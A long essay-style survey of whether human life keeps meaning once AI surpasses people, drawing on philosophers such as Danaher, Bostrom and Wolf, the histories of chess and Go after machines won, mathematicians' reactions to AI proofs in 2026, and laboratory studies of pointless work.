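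Whether O'Brien is right depends on what painting is for. A painter who wants the world to have better pictures should let the machine paint, but if she wants to look closely at a face and work out how to show what she sees, the machine can't do that for her. Most painters probably want both, and would lose only the first reason to paint. Jason Polak, commenting on Lederman's essay, objected that spectators watch a high jump to see a person jump, whereas in art they care about the finished product. Lederman replied that people might come to value artistic and intellectual work more in the way they now value the high jump.

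Another way to keep people busy would be to reserve some jobs for them by law. Cordasco and Véliz argue in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment* (2025) that this wouldn't support self-esteem, because workers would know that only the policy made them contributors. They recommend play instead, along with pursuing excellence in work with machines.

A chess tournament could support self-esteem when a protected job couldn't, even though people create the obstacles in both cases. The worker knows that a protected job doesn't meet the need it is supposed to meet, while a chess player doesn't claim to be meeting a need. Suits's Strivers and Seekers got into trouble because they wanted their games to be something other than games.

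### Danaher's utopia of games

John Danaher is the main defender of a life of games as something to look forward to. He argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that most work is bad for most people, so we should welcome machines that take it over. But he thinks these machines could also "sever" people from other sources of meaning. According to Scripter, Danaher mainly means intellectual and moral goods, such as making discoveries and relieving suffering. That leaves games and the enjoyment of beauty as sources of meaning.

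Danaher considers two responses. People could merge with machines to keep competing with them, which he calls the cyborg utopia, or they could give up competing and live mainly for games and other activities with no serious consequences for the rest of the world, which he calls the virtual utopia. He prefers the virtual utopia. A chess club or a football league would qualify, since it needn't involve headsets or computer simulations. The players would have real friends and develop real skills, and they could be brave or generous. If people disagreed about which life was best, they could form separate worlds and move between them, an idea Danaher takes from Nozick.

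The virtual utopia has an advantage over Nozick's experience machine, because the players aren't deceived. Someone who wins a tournament really has beaten the other players. But Danaher has to persuade us that trivial stakes are enough for a whole life. People who play games today usually also have children, jobs or causes, so enjoying a weekend of chess doesn't show what a life of nothing but games would be like.

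Danaher may also underestimate how many kinds of meaning a world dominated by AI would still offer. In *Meaningful Lives in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Lucas Scripter argues that he does, because activities that transform the person who does them set a "hard limit" on what AI can take over. An AI system could write a better essay about grief than I can, but it couldn't do my grieving. The same seems to be true of learning patience or coming to appreciate difficult music.

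Knell and Rüther also think Danaher's games are unnecessary. They argue in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* that a life without paid work loses some sources of meaning but can still be meaningful enough. They point to various kinds of social work and to more passive ways of engaging with things of value, which don't require people to change their way of life as much as Danaher expects.

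### Making oneself

Lederman's idea is similar to Scripter's. He thinks there is one real job no machine can take away, "the task of becoming and being ourselves". He compares it to making a work of art whose materials include a person's humour, temper, hobbies and kind of patience. Friedrich Nietzsche suggested something like this in 1882, when he praised people who give "style" to their character by surveying its strengths and weaknesses and fitting them into a plan.

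Polak objected that becoming yourself requires real objectives, which a solved world would lack. Lederman answered that rock climbing and reading many novels are part of who he is, though he isn't very good at climbing and will never write a novel. This is a fair reply about hobbies, but it works less well for courage or loyalty, which people develop by facing danger or standing by someone when that takes sacrifice. Climbers in a solved world could still face danger, but they would have to arrange it themselves.

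Bostrom's brain editing is a more serious threat to Scripter's hard limit, because it could give me any character I wanted while I slept. A person who wanted to be patient could become patient without years of difficult conversations with a teenage son. Nobody else could be patient in his place, but he would still have done little to become patient himself.

One reply is that he would still have to choose. Someone who could have any character would face more choices about what to be than people do now, and those choices would matter more. An AI system might advise him well, but there may be no best answer for it to find, as Chang and Paul argue about careers and children. Another reply is that how we get a trait can be part of the trait. If his patience came from those conversations, it includes knowing his son and remembering having lost his temper. An editor could add false memories, but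 then he would be wrong about his own life.

Wolf's condition also applies to self-fashioning, which on her view can give a life meaning only if the resulting character is worth having. Someone who spent decades perfecting a contemptuous manner would not meet that condition. Most of the traits we admire, such as kindness, are directed at something other than ourselves, so self-fashioning probably can't explain meaning on its own.

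### Understanding and the search for it

Aristotle thought that the best human activity was contemplating the truth, partly because people love it for its own sake and get nothing else from it. In this respect an oracle would be good news for people who contemplate, because they want to understand why things are as they are and don't need to be the first. Lederman finds the same idea in the Buddhist Pali Canon, in which seeing that all conditioned things are impermanent leads away from suffering. A person has to reach that understanding, but it doesn't matter whether someone else reached it first.

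Lederman suggests a secular version, in which understanding some truths is good in itself. Understanding how penicillin works may matter mainly because it helps people make the drug, but understanding mathematics or the nature of our existence could matter for its own sake. He adds that people would still need to weigh philosophical arguments and make up their own minds, even if machines produced all the new arguments.

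It isn't pointless for me to understand something that a machine already understands better, just as it isn't pointless for me to look at the view from a mountain after millions of people have seen it. The objection that my understanding adds nothing to the world treats understanding as a product that the world needs only so much of.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether searching for the truth matters as well as knowing it. Aristotle wrote that people who know spend their time more pleasantly than those who are still inquiring. In 1778 the German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing said he would humbly choose the search if God offered him all truth in one hand and, in the other, only the drive to search for it, with the certainty of always going wrong.

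An oracle that could teach, or that could edit brains, would give people the knowledge that Aristotle preferred to the search for it. Lessing could still search, but with the answers always within reach, his search would be a game like Seeker's. Aristotle's version of the account therefore holds up better under superintelligence, provided that people can understand what the machines find.

Lederman doesn't find this consoling. He was trained to produce knowledge, and a life of acquiring it isn't the one he was brought up to be proud of. But his reaction doesn't show that understanding is worth less than discovery.

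The account does need objective worth, because not every truth is worth understanding. John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and this man learns true things all day. Anyone who thinks a physicist's understanding contributes more to a meaningful life must explain why some truths matter more than others. Usefulness can't be the explanation, since the machines already have all the useful truths.

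### Love and friendship

Aristotle also said that nobody would choose to live without friends, even with every other good. Lederman told commenters on his essay that one reader thought he was a bit of an alien for not seeing that caring for family and friends is the only real source of meaning.

Love seems safe from machines because it is for a particular person. Niko Kolodny argued in 2003 that the relationship itself justifies love. Suppose a man loves his friend Anna, who is funny and kind. If those qualities were his reasons for loving her, he should prefer a companion who is funnier and kinder, and a machine could be both. On Kolodny's account, his reason is his relationship with Anna, who came to his father's funeral and has argued with him about films for twenty years. A funnier, kinder newcomer doesn't have that history with him, so he has no reason to replace her.

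A machine that made better jokes could still do harm by making people less likely to start such friendships. Whether a friendship with a machine could replace one depends on whether the machine can care about anyone. If it can't, the person's affection goes unreturned, however good the conversation is. If it can, the friendship might be real, and people would gain a new kind of friend.

A harder question is what friends would do for each other. Wolf began her 2010 book with things people do out of love instead of self-interest or duty, such as visiting a brother in hospital, helping a friend move house and staying up all night to sew a daughter's Halloween costume. A robot could move the furniture without scratching it and sew a better costume in minutes, but it couldn't be the sister who comes to visit. The daughter might still prefer the costume her mother made, but the friend who is moving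 would probably prefer the robot's help.

Love would remain, but people would have fewer ways to show it by being useful. In the last chapter of Edith Wharton's *The Age of Innocence*, which Lederman discusses, the ageing Newland Archer wonders whether young people who are so sure of getting what they want can feel their hearts beat as his did. He has a point, since people often learn how much a friend cares from what the friend gives up for them. But no machine can make people sure of being loved back. A marriage proposal in Bostrom's utopia could still be refused, and technology that prevented refusals would destroy what the person proposing wanted.

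Love fits Wolf's view well. The person who loves supplies the attraction, and few would dispute that another person is worth caring about. Wolf is more doubtful that a life devoted entirely to a goldfish is meaningful.

### Enjoyment and boredom

A simpler response is that people could have a wonderful time. Lederman expects great art made by machines and journeys to Mars. Bostrom puts pleasure first among his reasons for optimism, followed by the richness of experience. He wants people to delight in things that deserve it, such as great beauty, which makes his utopia better than one in which everybody just takes a happiness drug.

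Unlike the other accounts, this one doesn't require meaning. Hyman Rosen, who had been retired for more than four years, wrote in a comment on Lederman's essay that he watches films, plays video games and reads books. He said he was happy and looked only for "low-key entertainment", not meaning. Perhaps many people would be content to live this way. Wolf would answer that contentment is different from meaning. In 1997 she invented a character called the Blob, who spends every day watching television comedies with a beer in hand. She thought such a life could be pleasant but still clearly meaningless.

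Art and travel can be more than that. A woman who has spent years learning to hear what is happening in a string quartet is engaging with something worthwhile, even if she never plays a note. The value comes partly from the music and her understanding of it, so the account needs objective worth after all, which brings it much closer to the account based on understanding.

Pleasure may also run out. Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that an endless life would become unbearable for anyone with a fixed character. He used the example of a woman in a Čapek play who has been 42 for three hundred years and no longer cares about anything, because everything that could happen to a person like her has already happened. Bostrom replies that technology could remove the feeling of boredom, but could not so easily prevent a life from becoming repetitive and uninteresting. People could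 put that off by changing and growing, though someone who changed enough might eventually be more like a different person.

### Purposes that name a person

Bostrom opens the description of his book with a greyhound that catches the mechanical lure, and asks what the dog would do with it. His answer includes two kinds of purpose. One kind is artificial purposes, which people take on for the sake of having them, as the players do in Suits's games. Hammerton, reviewing Bostrom, notes that AI could design challenges that make full use of people's enhanced abilities. Bostrom thinks technology could also help people who can't take an invented goal seriously, by making them really want it. This is very close to the injection that Taylor imagined for Sisyphus.

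Bostrom thinks some natural purposes, which exist before anyone goes looking for them, would survive because they call for a particular person's effort. A grandmother might ask her grandson to carry her ashes to the top of a hill she loved. A drone could do this faster and scatter the ashes more evenly, but she asked him to do it. Traditions can also depend on who carries them out. A family that has lit candles for its dead every November for two centuries would not continue the custom by having a machine light them.

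The grandmother's request is less gimmicky than the promise to be sad unless somebody climbs Everest, because she had her own reason for it and would have made it even if there were plenty of useful work to do. But if people made such requests mainly to keep one another busy, the resulting purposes would be artificial too.

These purposes might also be too small to fill a life, since the grandson needs only an afternoon for the ashes. Bostrom replies that urgent needs keep us from noticing them today, much as the sun hides the stars. That is plausible for the candles, which already matter a great deal to some busy people. But even if we noticed these purposes more, they might not grow to fill the space left by work.

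Bostrom needs something larger, which his own theory of meaning calls "encompassing transcendental purpose". Such a purpose must be able to shape a large part of a person's life, and the person must have a strong reason to adopt it that comes from outside their everyday existence. A religious calling would fit, and so might devotion to a great artistic tradition. Hammerton reports that the theory doesn't require people to produce anything good. Someone could have a meaningful life by loving and appreciating the good that already exists.

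This is how Bostrom answers Metz, who thinks a meaningful life has to produce value. Hammerton thinks the theory deserves consideration but isn't groundbreaking. He objects that Bostrom has no way to weigh pleasure against meaning. He also says Bostrom shows that utopian lives have meaning on one plausible theory, but never systematically defends that theory against those on which they don't. Finally, he says Bostrom begins the book by claiming that thinking about utopia could help us with choices that are coming soon, but never returns to the point or explains how.

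The most serious weakness in Bostrom's account is that it lacks a systematic defence. Anyone can conclude that meaning will survive by choosing a definition that machines don't threaten. To persuade a follower of Metz, Bostrom would have to show that his definition also gives the right results for lives today. For instance, if it implies that a nurse who dislikes her job but saves many lives has a less meaningful life than someone who admires cathedrals, he would have to explain why.

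### Religious accounts

Many religions offer a purpose of the kind Bostrom describes. Thomas Aquinas held that complete happiness consists in seeing God, and the Westminster Shorter Catechism of 1647 states that man's chief end is to glorify God and enjoy him forever. Superintelligence would make little difference to either purpose. A machine could compose a more beautiful prayer, but if prayer is a way of relating to God, it can't pray on a person's behalf.

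Christian churches also teach that people should help those in need. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus tells his followers to care for the hungry, the sick and prisoners, among others. Machines could feed all the hungry, and Christians ought to be glad of that. But the instruction for the sick and prisoners is to visit them, and people may want a visit from another person.

Pope Leo XIV has made the subject a theme of his papacy. Lederman lists him with the pessimists because he has spoken of the threats that AI poses to "human dignity, labor and justice". Leo said in 2025 that he chose his name partly after Leo XIII, who wrote an encyclical about workers during the first industrial revolution. Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI.

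Catholic teaching on work gives some support to both sides. John Paul II argued in *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that the value of work comes first from the person who does it, and only then from what it produces. On this view, a person keeps the same dignity when a machine produces more, which counts against the idea that people without useful work are worth less. But John Paul also thought that by working, people become more fully human and share in God's creation. A world with nothing for them to do would therefore be a loss, unless activities like gardening or raising children still counted as work. They probably would for him, since he used the word for almost any human activity, paid or unpaid.

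The obvious objection is that these accounts help only if God exists, or at least help only people who believe that God exists. Even for believers, being part of a powerful being's plan isn't enough to make life meaningful. Nozick pointed out in 1981 that we wouldn't find our lives meaningful if we learned that a higher power had created us to be food for travellers from another galaxy. Most believers would answer that God's purposes are good and the travellers' are not. This is reasonable, but it means that they also rely on objective worth.

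### How much depends on objective worth

Religion, understanding and Bostrom's larger purpose all depend on some things being worth caring about regardless of what anyone feels. Love depends on this less obviously, since many people would say that a mother's love gives her life meaning even if we can't explain what makes her child worthy of it. Games depend on it only if we ask why a hard game is better than an easy one, and low-key entertainment doesn't depend on it at all.

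A sceptic about objective worth doesn't have to accept that the injection would make Sisyphus's life meaningful. Scripter distinguishes thin theories, on which meaning depends only on a person's attitudes, from thick ones, on which it comes from attachments built up over a lifetime. On a thick theory, a newly injected desire doesn't yet give Sisyphus's life meaning because it has no history. A retired footballer who has followed the same team since childhood does have such an attachment, and it can give meaning whether or not football has objective worth. But after fifty years of contented rolling, Sisyphus would have one too, and Wolf could still object that he was wasting his time.

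Wolf admits that she has no complete theory of what makes something worthwhile, so her view is hard to apply to unfamiliar lives. It clearly allows for a life of friendship and music and excludes the Blob, but it does not settle whether someone who spends sixty years becoming excellent at a computer game that a machine designed for them has a meaningful life.

Still, a superior machine mostly affects the value of a person's results. It doesn't make Bach's music less beautiful or a brother less worth visiting. On Wolf's view, people could therefore have things worth caring about long after they ran out of useful things to do.

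## Chess, Go and mathematics after machines surpassed people

Since 1997, chess players have lived with machines that can beat the world champion, so chess is the longest-running test of whether people keep caring about something after they stop being the best at it. Go players have been in the same position since 2016, and mathematicians began to face it in 2026.

### Chess since Deep Blue

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version the year before, and six games were too few to show which was stronger. The doubt ended in 2006, when the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. No world champion has since played a serious match against a top program on equal terms.

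Chess ratings give an idea of the gap. If one player's rating is d points below another's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a draw counts as half a point. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any person has had. The best programs have ratings of around 3,600, though they earn these against other programs, so the comparison is rough. With a gap of 700 points, Carlsen at his best could expect fewer than two points from 100 games.

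People play more chess than ever. Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts are inactive, but in January 2023 more than 10 million members used the site on a single day. Lockdowns, popular streamers and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* caused much of this boom. Chess programs also helped a little. Broadcasts now show a program's estimate of who is winning, so a beginner can see at once when a grandmaster has made a mistake.

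Chess programs also have their own championship, which anyone can watch free online. They play far better than any person, but their audience is tiny compared with that of a human title match, so most spectators evidently come to see people.

For a while, people still seemed able to contribute to the best chess by working with programs. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were good at deciding which program to trust in which position. As programs improved, people had less and less to add. Correspondence chess allows players to use programs, and almost every game between its top players now ends in a draw.

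### Preparation, cheating and random starting positions

Professional chess players use programs to prepare their openings, sometimes for twenty moves or more, so two players can reach a level position from memory. In the 2018 world championship, Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve regular games, which had never happened in a title match. Carlsen won the tie-break, which was played at a faster pace. Four years later he announced that he wouldn't defend the title because he wasn't motivated to play another match. He kept playing in other events and remained the top-rated player.

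One response is to make preparation useless. In 1996 Bobby Fischer proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours (4 × 4 = 16 ways), the queen can take any of the six squares left, the two knights take two of the remaining five (10 ways), and the king goes between the rooks on the last three squares. This gives

16 × 6 × 10 = 960

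starting positions, too many for anyone to memorise openings for all of them. Carlsen and the businessman Jan Henric Buettner started a series of elite tournaments with these rules in 2024.

The rules of Chess960 make players think for themselves from the first move, though a program would still beat Carlsen from any of the 960 starting positions. In Suits's terms, programs had given players an efficient way around the difficulty of the opening, and the players changed the rules to restore that difficulty.

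Cheating is harder to deal with, since a phone can now play better than the world champion. In 2019 the international chess federation, FIDE, caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet during a tournament, and later banned him for six years. In September 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to the 19-year-old Hans Niemann, and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted cheating online when he was younger, but denied ever cheating in person. FIDE's investigators found no evidence that he had cheated in the game against Carlsen.

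Because players can cheat by consulting a machine, they face suspicion, and a brilliant move by an unknown teenager may bring an accusation instead of applause. People object to cheating because they care whether a person found the move, not only whether the move is good.

### Go since AlphaGo

Lee Sedol had won 18 international titles when he lost 4–1 to AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. In the second game the program played a move that it estimated a person would choose once in 10,000 times. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had given about the same probability. In May 2017 the program beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

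Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one again, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had other reasons to leave, including a long dispute with the Korean Go association. In a 2024 interview with the New York Times, he said he had learned Go as an art that two players make together, and that he had stopped enjoying it after AI arrived.

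These are different losses, because a person can no longer be the best at Go, unless programs don't count, but can still create something with an opponent. That may feel less creative, though, if both players know that a program could point out the right move. Most professionals kept playing, so Lee's reaction wasn't inevitable. Shin Jin-seo, who became the leading player of the next generation, was 15 when AlphaGo beat Lee. Fans nicknamed him after artificial intelligence because he plays so much like the programs. This fits Lederman's expectation that people who grow up with superior machines will find them easier to accept, although two players are very little evidence.

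The best data come from a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the program's choice would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player's move was three percentage points worse. They also recorded when each game first differed from every earlier game in the data.

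The quality of human Go play had changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also left known sequences more often, and their new moves tended to be better than those introduced before AlphaGo. The researchers suggested that AI had encouraged players to break with tradition and explore.

Part of the improvement could be imitation, because players who copy the openings a program often plays will score well when a similar program grades their moves. A separate study by Sukwoong Choi and colleagues also suggests imitation. It found that professionals improved most in the early part of the game, where memory helps most, and that younger players gained more than older ones. Neither study shows whether players enjoyed the game more or found it more meaningful, so Lee could have been right about what he had lost even if everyone else was playing better.

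Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and by 2023 it was winning more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Its main method was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method the program had found and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play. A machine can therefore be far better than people in almost every game and still lose to an amateur in an unusual one.

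Go has had no boom like the one in chess. In Japan, the number of players had been falling for decades before AlphaGo. A game's popularity seems to depend much more on films, schools and fashion than on whether machines play it better than people do.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians had less time than chess and Go players to get used to the idea of machines surpassing people. Fortune (2026) reported that 16 researchers published the Leiden Declaration in June, urging the profession to set rules on transparency, credit and peer review before AI changed the field. In July a Claude model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told the magazine, "I think it's a great time to be alive, personally."

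A few days later, Terence Tao addressed the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. He spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" and told colleagues to ask why they do mathematics at all (Howlett, 2026, *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*).

OpenAI's ten results in August affected some people more personally. One was on a problem in quantum information that Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student, which led to some of the work he is proudest of. Yuen (2026), *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, begins with "Wow" and describes "a complicated mix of feelings".

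After the Navier–Stokes announcement in September, Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) that he expected to prove any future theorems for enjoyment or edification, not because anyone needed him to. He called human mathematicians "dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth", in a passage that Quanta Magazine quoted in *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). His 13-year-old daughter joked that if she wanted to become a mathematician, she had maybe two more weeks. He no longer had any idea what to tell his graduate students when they asked about careers.

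Students at Berkeley put the same question to Ken Ono on September 10, two days after the announcement. Ono, a number theorist, had taken leave from the University of Virginia to join the AI company Axiom Math, according to Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it* (2026). He told about 150 students, postdocs and professors that they might be entering "a profession that might not even exist". Quanta Magazine describes an angry audience that interrupted every slide. Ono said that mathematicians would do their very best to prevent the future the students feared. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted one student's reply from the article: "What are you doing? What is your 'very best'?" The user added that the article doesn't give Ono's answer.

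Others tried to slow things down. That month, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society asked its president to declare an AI "emergency" (Luckhurst, 2026, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*). When Caltech undergraduates announced a weekend contest to try AI on unsolved problems, hundreds of mathematicians signed a letter asking them to cancel it (Learning Curve, *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod*).

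### What mathematicians say they are losing

Matt Baker, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, was angry, grieving and excited at once when he wrote *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, just after the Navier–Stokes announcement. He called AI a fantastic tool that had helped him prove theorems and understand ideas, and he expected it to become at least as creative as the best mathematicians. He then asked why, if the point of mathematics is to discover and understand truths and AI helps with both, so many of his colleagues were miserable.

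He answered that many of them really value the illumination that comes from proving something new, along with their community and their role as keepers of a very old body of knowledge. Much like Bessis, Baker thinks mathematicians have long used good publications as a proxy for ability. He expects they will now have to separate skills they used to treat as the same.

He also quotes, with permission, a more personal account by his colleague Josephine Yu. When she reads a paper, she marvels at the people who had the ideas, and when she does research, she feels she has joined a conversation thousands of years old. She expects machines talking to machines to dominate that conversation from now on. She compares AI mathematics to an album of AI-generated songs by her favourite band, and says she wouldn't buy such an album. She also worries that AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation",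 who need time to struggle with problems.

Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then joined OpenAI, but he has a similar concern. The newsletter Noahpinion, in *The end of the age of heroes*, quotes him as saying he does mathematics largely because he enjoys it and is good at it. He thinks many people who mainly enjoy solving problems might not want to continue if that part disappeared.

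These are losses to mathematicians, but Tao has suggested that mathematics itself could lose too. In a passage that Baker quotes, he says, much as Thurston did, that problems matter mainly for the ideas people develop while trying to solve them. If AI solves a problem too early, and nobody can see how, people may never develop those ideas. Whether this happens depends partly on how much they can learn from AI's proofs afterwards.

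AI has not finished mathematics, though some of the despair rests on the idea that it has. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems the company gave it before the October release. Baker has dozens of problems in his notebooks that the public models can't solve, and says he could easily think of harder ones. But a problem that today's AI can't solve gives a mathematician useful work only if the mathematician can solve it before the next model does.

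### The race over Unique Games

Dor Minzer and his two students rushed out their proof of the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture in September because the next AI model seemed to them only days away.

A month's delay could have lost Fei, Minzer and Wang credit for their theorem, and credit matters a great deal to doctoral students who will soon need jobs. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) also includes a statement that the mathematical ideas were their own and that they had used ChatGPT only for polishing and proofreading. Readers would have had more trouble believing this if OpenAI had published first.

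The machine overtook its human rivals with help from their own work. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a guide to the October release, lists the earlier work used in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a theorem by Subhash Khot, Minzer and Muli Safra, and a method that Minzer had helped to develop. Minzer therefore made a real contribution to the proof he was racing against, but the next proof may not need anything new from him.

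People may still be needed to explain such proofs. Bill Gasarch, who shares a blog with Fortnow, predicts in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) that people will eventually read and repair the AI papers and write enlightening versions of them. But according to the same post, Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one, which weakens the prediction.

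### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem. The committee worried about an overwhelming number of submissions and about speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results.

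Each author may now submit at most five papers, under their own name, and the organisers post every submission publicly. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantive use. They must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a human author must give the talk and be visible in it, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

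STOC received 1,665 submissions, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 its committee expected and up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. Huiberts (2026) notes in *The STOC Video* that the conference has asked authors for a video since 2020, but the video can now determine whether a paper is accepted. Nobody knows yet how well this works, because authors won't hear the decisions until February 2027. AI can also write a script for the speaker, and viewers of a 30-minute recording can't ask follow-up questions.

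### Why chess is a poor guide to research

Baker expects mathematicians to keep doing mathematics even if computers do it better, "for the same reason that humans still play chess". Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, thinks that solving problems without AI will become a hobby or a sport, like running races in a world with cars. They are probably right that some people will do this, but research lacks several of the things that protected chess.

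Chess players compete with each other and can ban programs from their games. A program playing perfectly elsewhere takes nothing away from them, and there is still a human world champion. In mathematics, only one person or machine can be the first to solve a problem, so a ban in one department is useless if a company can publish the proof the next morning. This helps explain why hundreds of mathematicians objected to a student contest. They saw open problems as something like a shared supply, and the students were about to use some of it up.

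Chess also has millions of viewers, who watch because they like seeing people play. Hardly anyone outside mathematics watches mathematicians work, and universities and governments have paid for research largely because of what it produces. Smith replies that mathematicians are very cheap. He estimates that academic mathematicians in the United States earn at most $4–5 billion a year in total, and notes that most of them earn it mainly by teaching. A richer society could easily afford to keep paying people to understand mathematics, but that doesn't show that it would.

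Boston Review quotes a weak argument that AI will solve mathematics because it solved Go and both are games. Mathematics may now become more like a game, though, if people solve problems mainly for the challenge. It will then have lost some of what people used to value in it.

STOC's rules can be seen as a step towards the way chess works. In a talk, a person has to show an audience what they can do, which is harder to delegate than a written proof. A conference can require this because its members want to learn from each other, but a company that needs a faster algorithm has no reason to care whether anybody gave a good talk about it.

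### What this suggests for medicine, teaching and art

If this comparison is right, people will still be needed where others want a person to do the work, but not where others mainly want the result.

People value medicine mostly for its results. A patient with an infection has much stronger reasons to care about the outcome than someone who reads a theorem. Once machines were clearly better at diagnosis and surgery, doctors would lose those tasks first and keep the parts of the job in which company or trust matters. Laws and professional licences could delay this for a long time, whereas nothing could cause a similar delay in mathematics.

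The evidence from teaching is more mixed. Chess players can get a near-perfect assessment of any move for free, yet many still pay a coach, who notices bad habits and gets them to practise. This suggests that people will want human teachers even when machines know more. The evidence is weaker for machines that can also coach, because chess programs couldn't do so for most of the time since they surpassed people. Baker expects universities to value good teaching and clear explanation more, because research ability alone won't be enough.

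The prediction for art depends on the job. A concert is like a chess match, because the audience comes to see someone play. A stock photograph for a website is like a lemma, since the buyer rarely cares who made it. Novels and albums are harder to classify. Yu said she wouldn't buy the AI-generated album but understood that many people would.

### How far three cases can go

There are few cases, and they cover very different lengths of time. Chess players have had 29 years to adapt, Go players ten, and most mathematicians only a few months. The anger at Berkeley may fade, or the students may turn out to be right. Chess and Go are also games with fixed rules, and both had professional players, sponsors and tournaments long before machines surpassed people.

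We also hear mainly from people at the top of their fields. A reader of Smith's essay described their father, an anonymous company employee who knew more about birds than anyone else in the area. Late in his life, strangers at a nature reserve recognised him and reverently asked if it was him. An app can now identify the birds, and the reader pointed out that technology has also taken over from people who knew every back road or could diagnose an engine by its sound. Nobody has counted these losses, and they may be much more common than Lee's.

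The most important limit of these examples is that all three communities live in a world where people are still needed for most things. Professional chess players' prize money comes from sponsors whose customers have jobs. Many amateurs play to relax after doing work that somebody needed. Lee could leave Go to design board games and teach at a university. Aaronson may never again be needed to prove a theorem, but he wrote in the same post that he still unloads the dishwasher and puts his children to bed. None of these people has lost every way of being useful, so we can't infer from their experience how someone who had would feel.

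## Studies of people who are not needed or feel replaceable

Psychologists and economists have studied unemployed and retired people for decades. These people have lost more of their ways of being useful than the chess players and mathematicians whom machines have overtaken. Researchers have also made work pointless in laboratory experiments to see how people react, and asked people whose skills AI is overtaking how they feel. If a meaningful life depends on being needed, people should lose some sense of purpose when others stop needing them, and regain it when somebody needs them again.

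Most of these studies rely on what people say about themselves, such as whether their daily activities seem trivial to them. The answers show whether people feel that their lives have a purpose. On a theory like Wolf's, people could be mistaken about whether their lives have one.

### Pointless work in the laboratory

In *Man's search for meaning* (2008), Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec paid 40 male Harvard students to build small Lego figures called Bionicles. The first figure earned $2.00, the next $1.89 and so on, and each student decided when to stop. For half the students, the finished figures piled up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each finished figure apart while the student was building the next one, then handed back the same pieces. The researchers named this the Sisyphus condition.

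Students who could see their finished figures built 10.6 on average, and those in the Sisyphus condition built 7.2. The typical student in the Sisyphus condition stopped when the pay fell to $1.40, compared with $1.01 for the others. Fast builders earn more per hour, so they have more reason to continue. They made many more figures than slow builders when the figures stayed intact, but in the Sisyphus condition there was no clear connection between speed and the number built.

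In another experiment, 104 MIT students searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter s, again for less pay with each sheet. They completed an average of about 9.0 sheets when they wrote their names on them and the experimenter looked over and filed each one. The average was 6.8 when the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking, and 6.3 when the experimenter shredded them immediately. The difference between 6.8 and 6.3 could easily be chance, so ignoring the work was about as discouraging as destroying it. Students who cared only about money should have done more sheets when their work was shredded, because nobody could have caught them cheating.

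The studies used small groups of students at two elite universities, and how long a student works for small payments is weak evidence about whether a life has meaning. Ariely and colleagues point out that all the students knew they were helping with research, so even the dismantled figures had some use.

Nobody needed the Lego figures in either condition. Students worked longer because their figures stayed in one piece, or because somebody looked at their sheets. A superior machine wouldn't take away either of these. People may want something to show for their effort, and want others to notice it. That explains the results at least as well as a wish to be needed.

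### Working with AI, then without it

Experiments with AI come closer to the situation people worry about. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments in which 3,562 people did office tasks such as writing an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did a different task alone, while others did both without AI.

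People wrote longer reports and warmer emails with ChatGPT, but did no better on the next task, when they worked without it. Dataconomy (2025) reports that in some cases they did slightly worse than people who had never used it. According to Fortune (2025), their intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake) fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. They also felt more in control once they were working alone.

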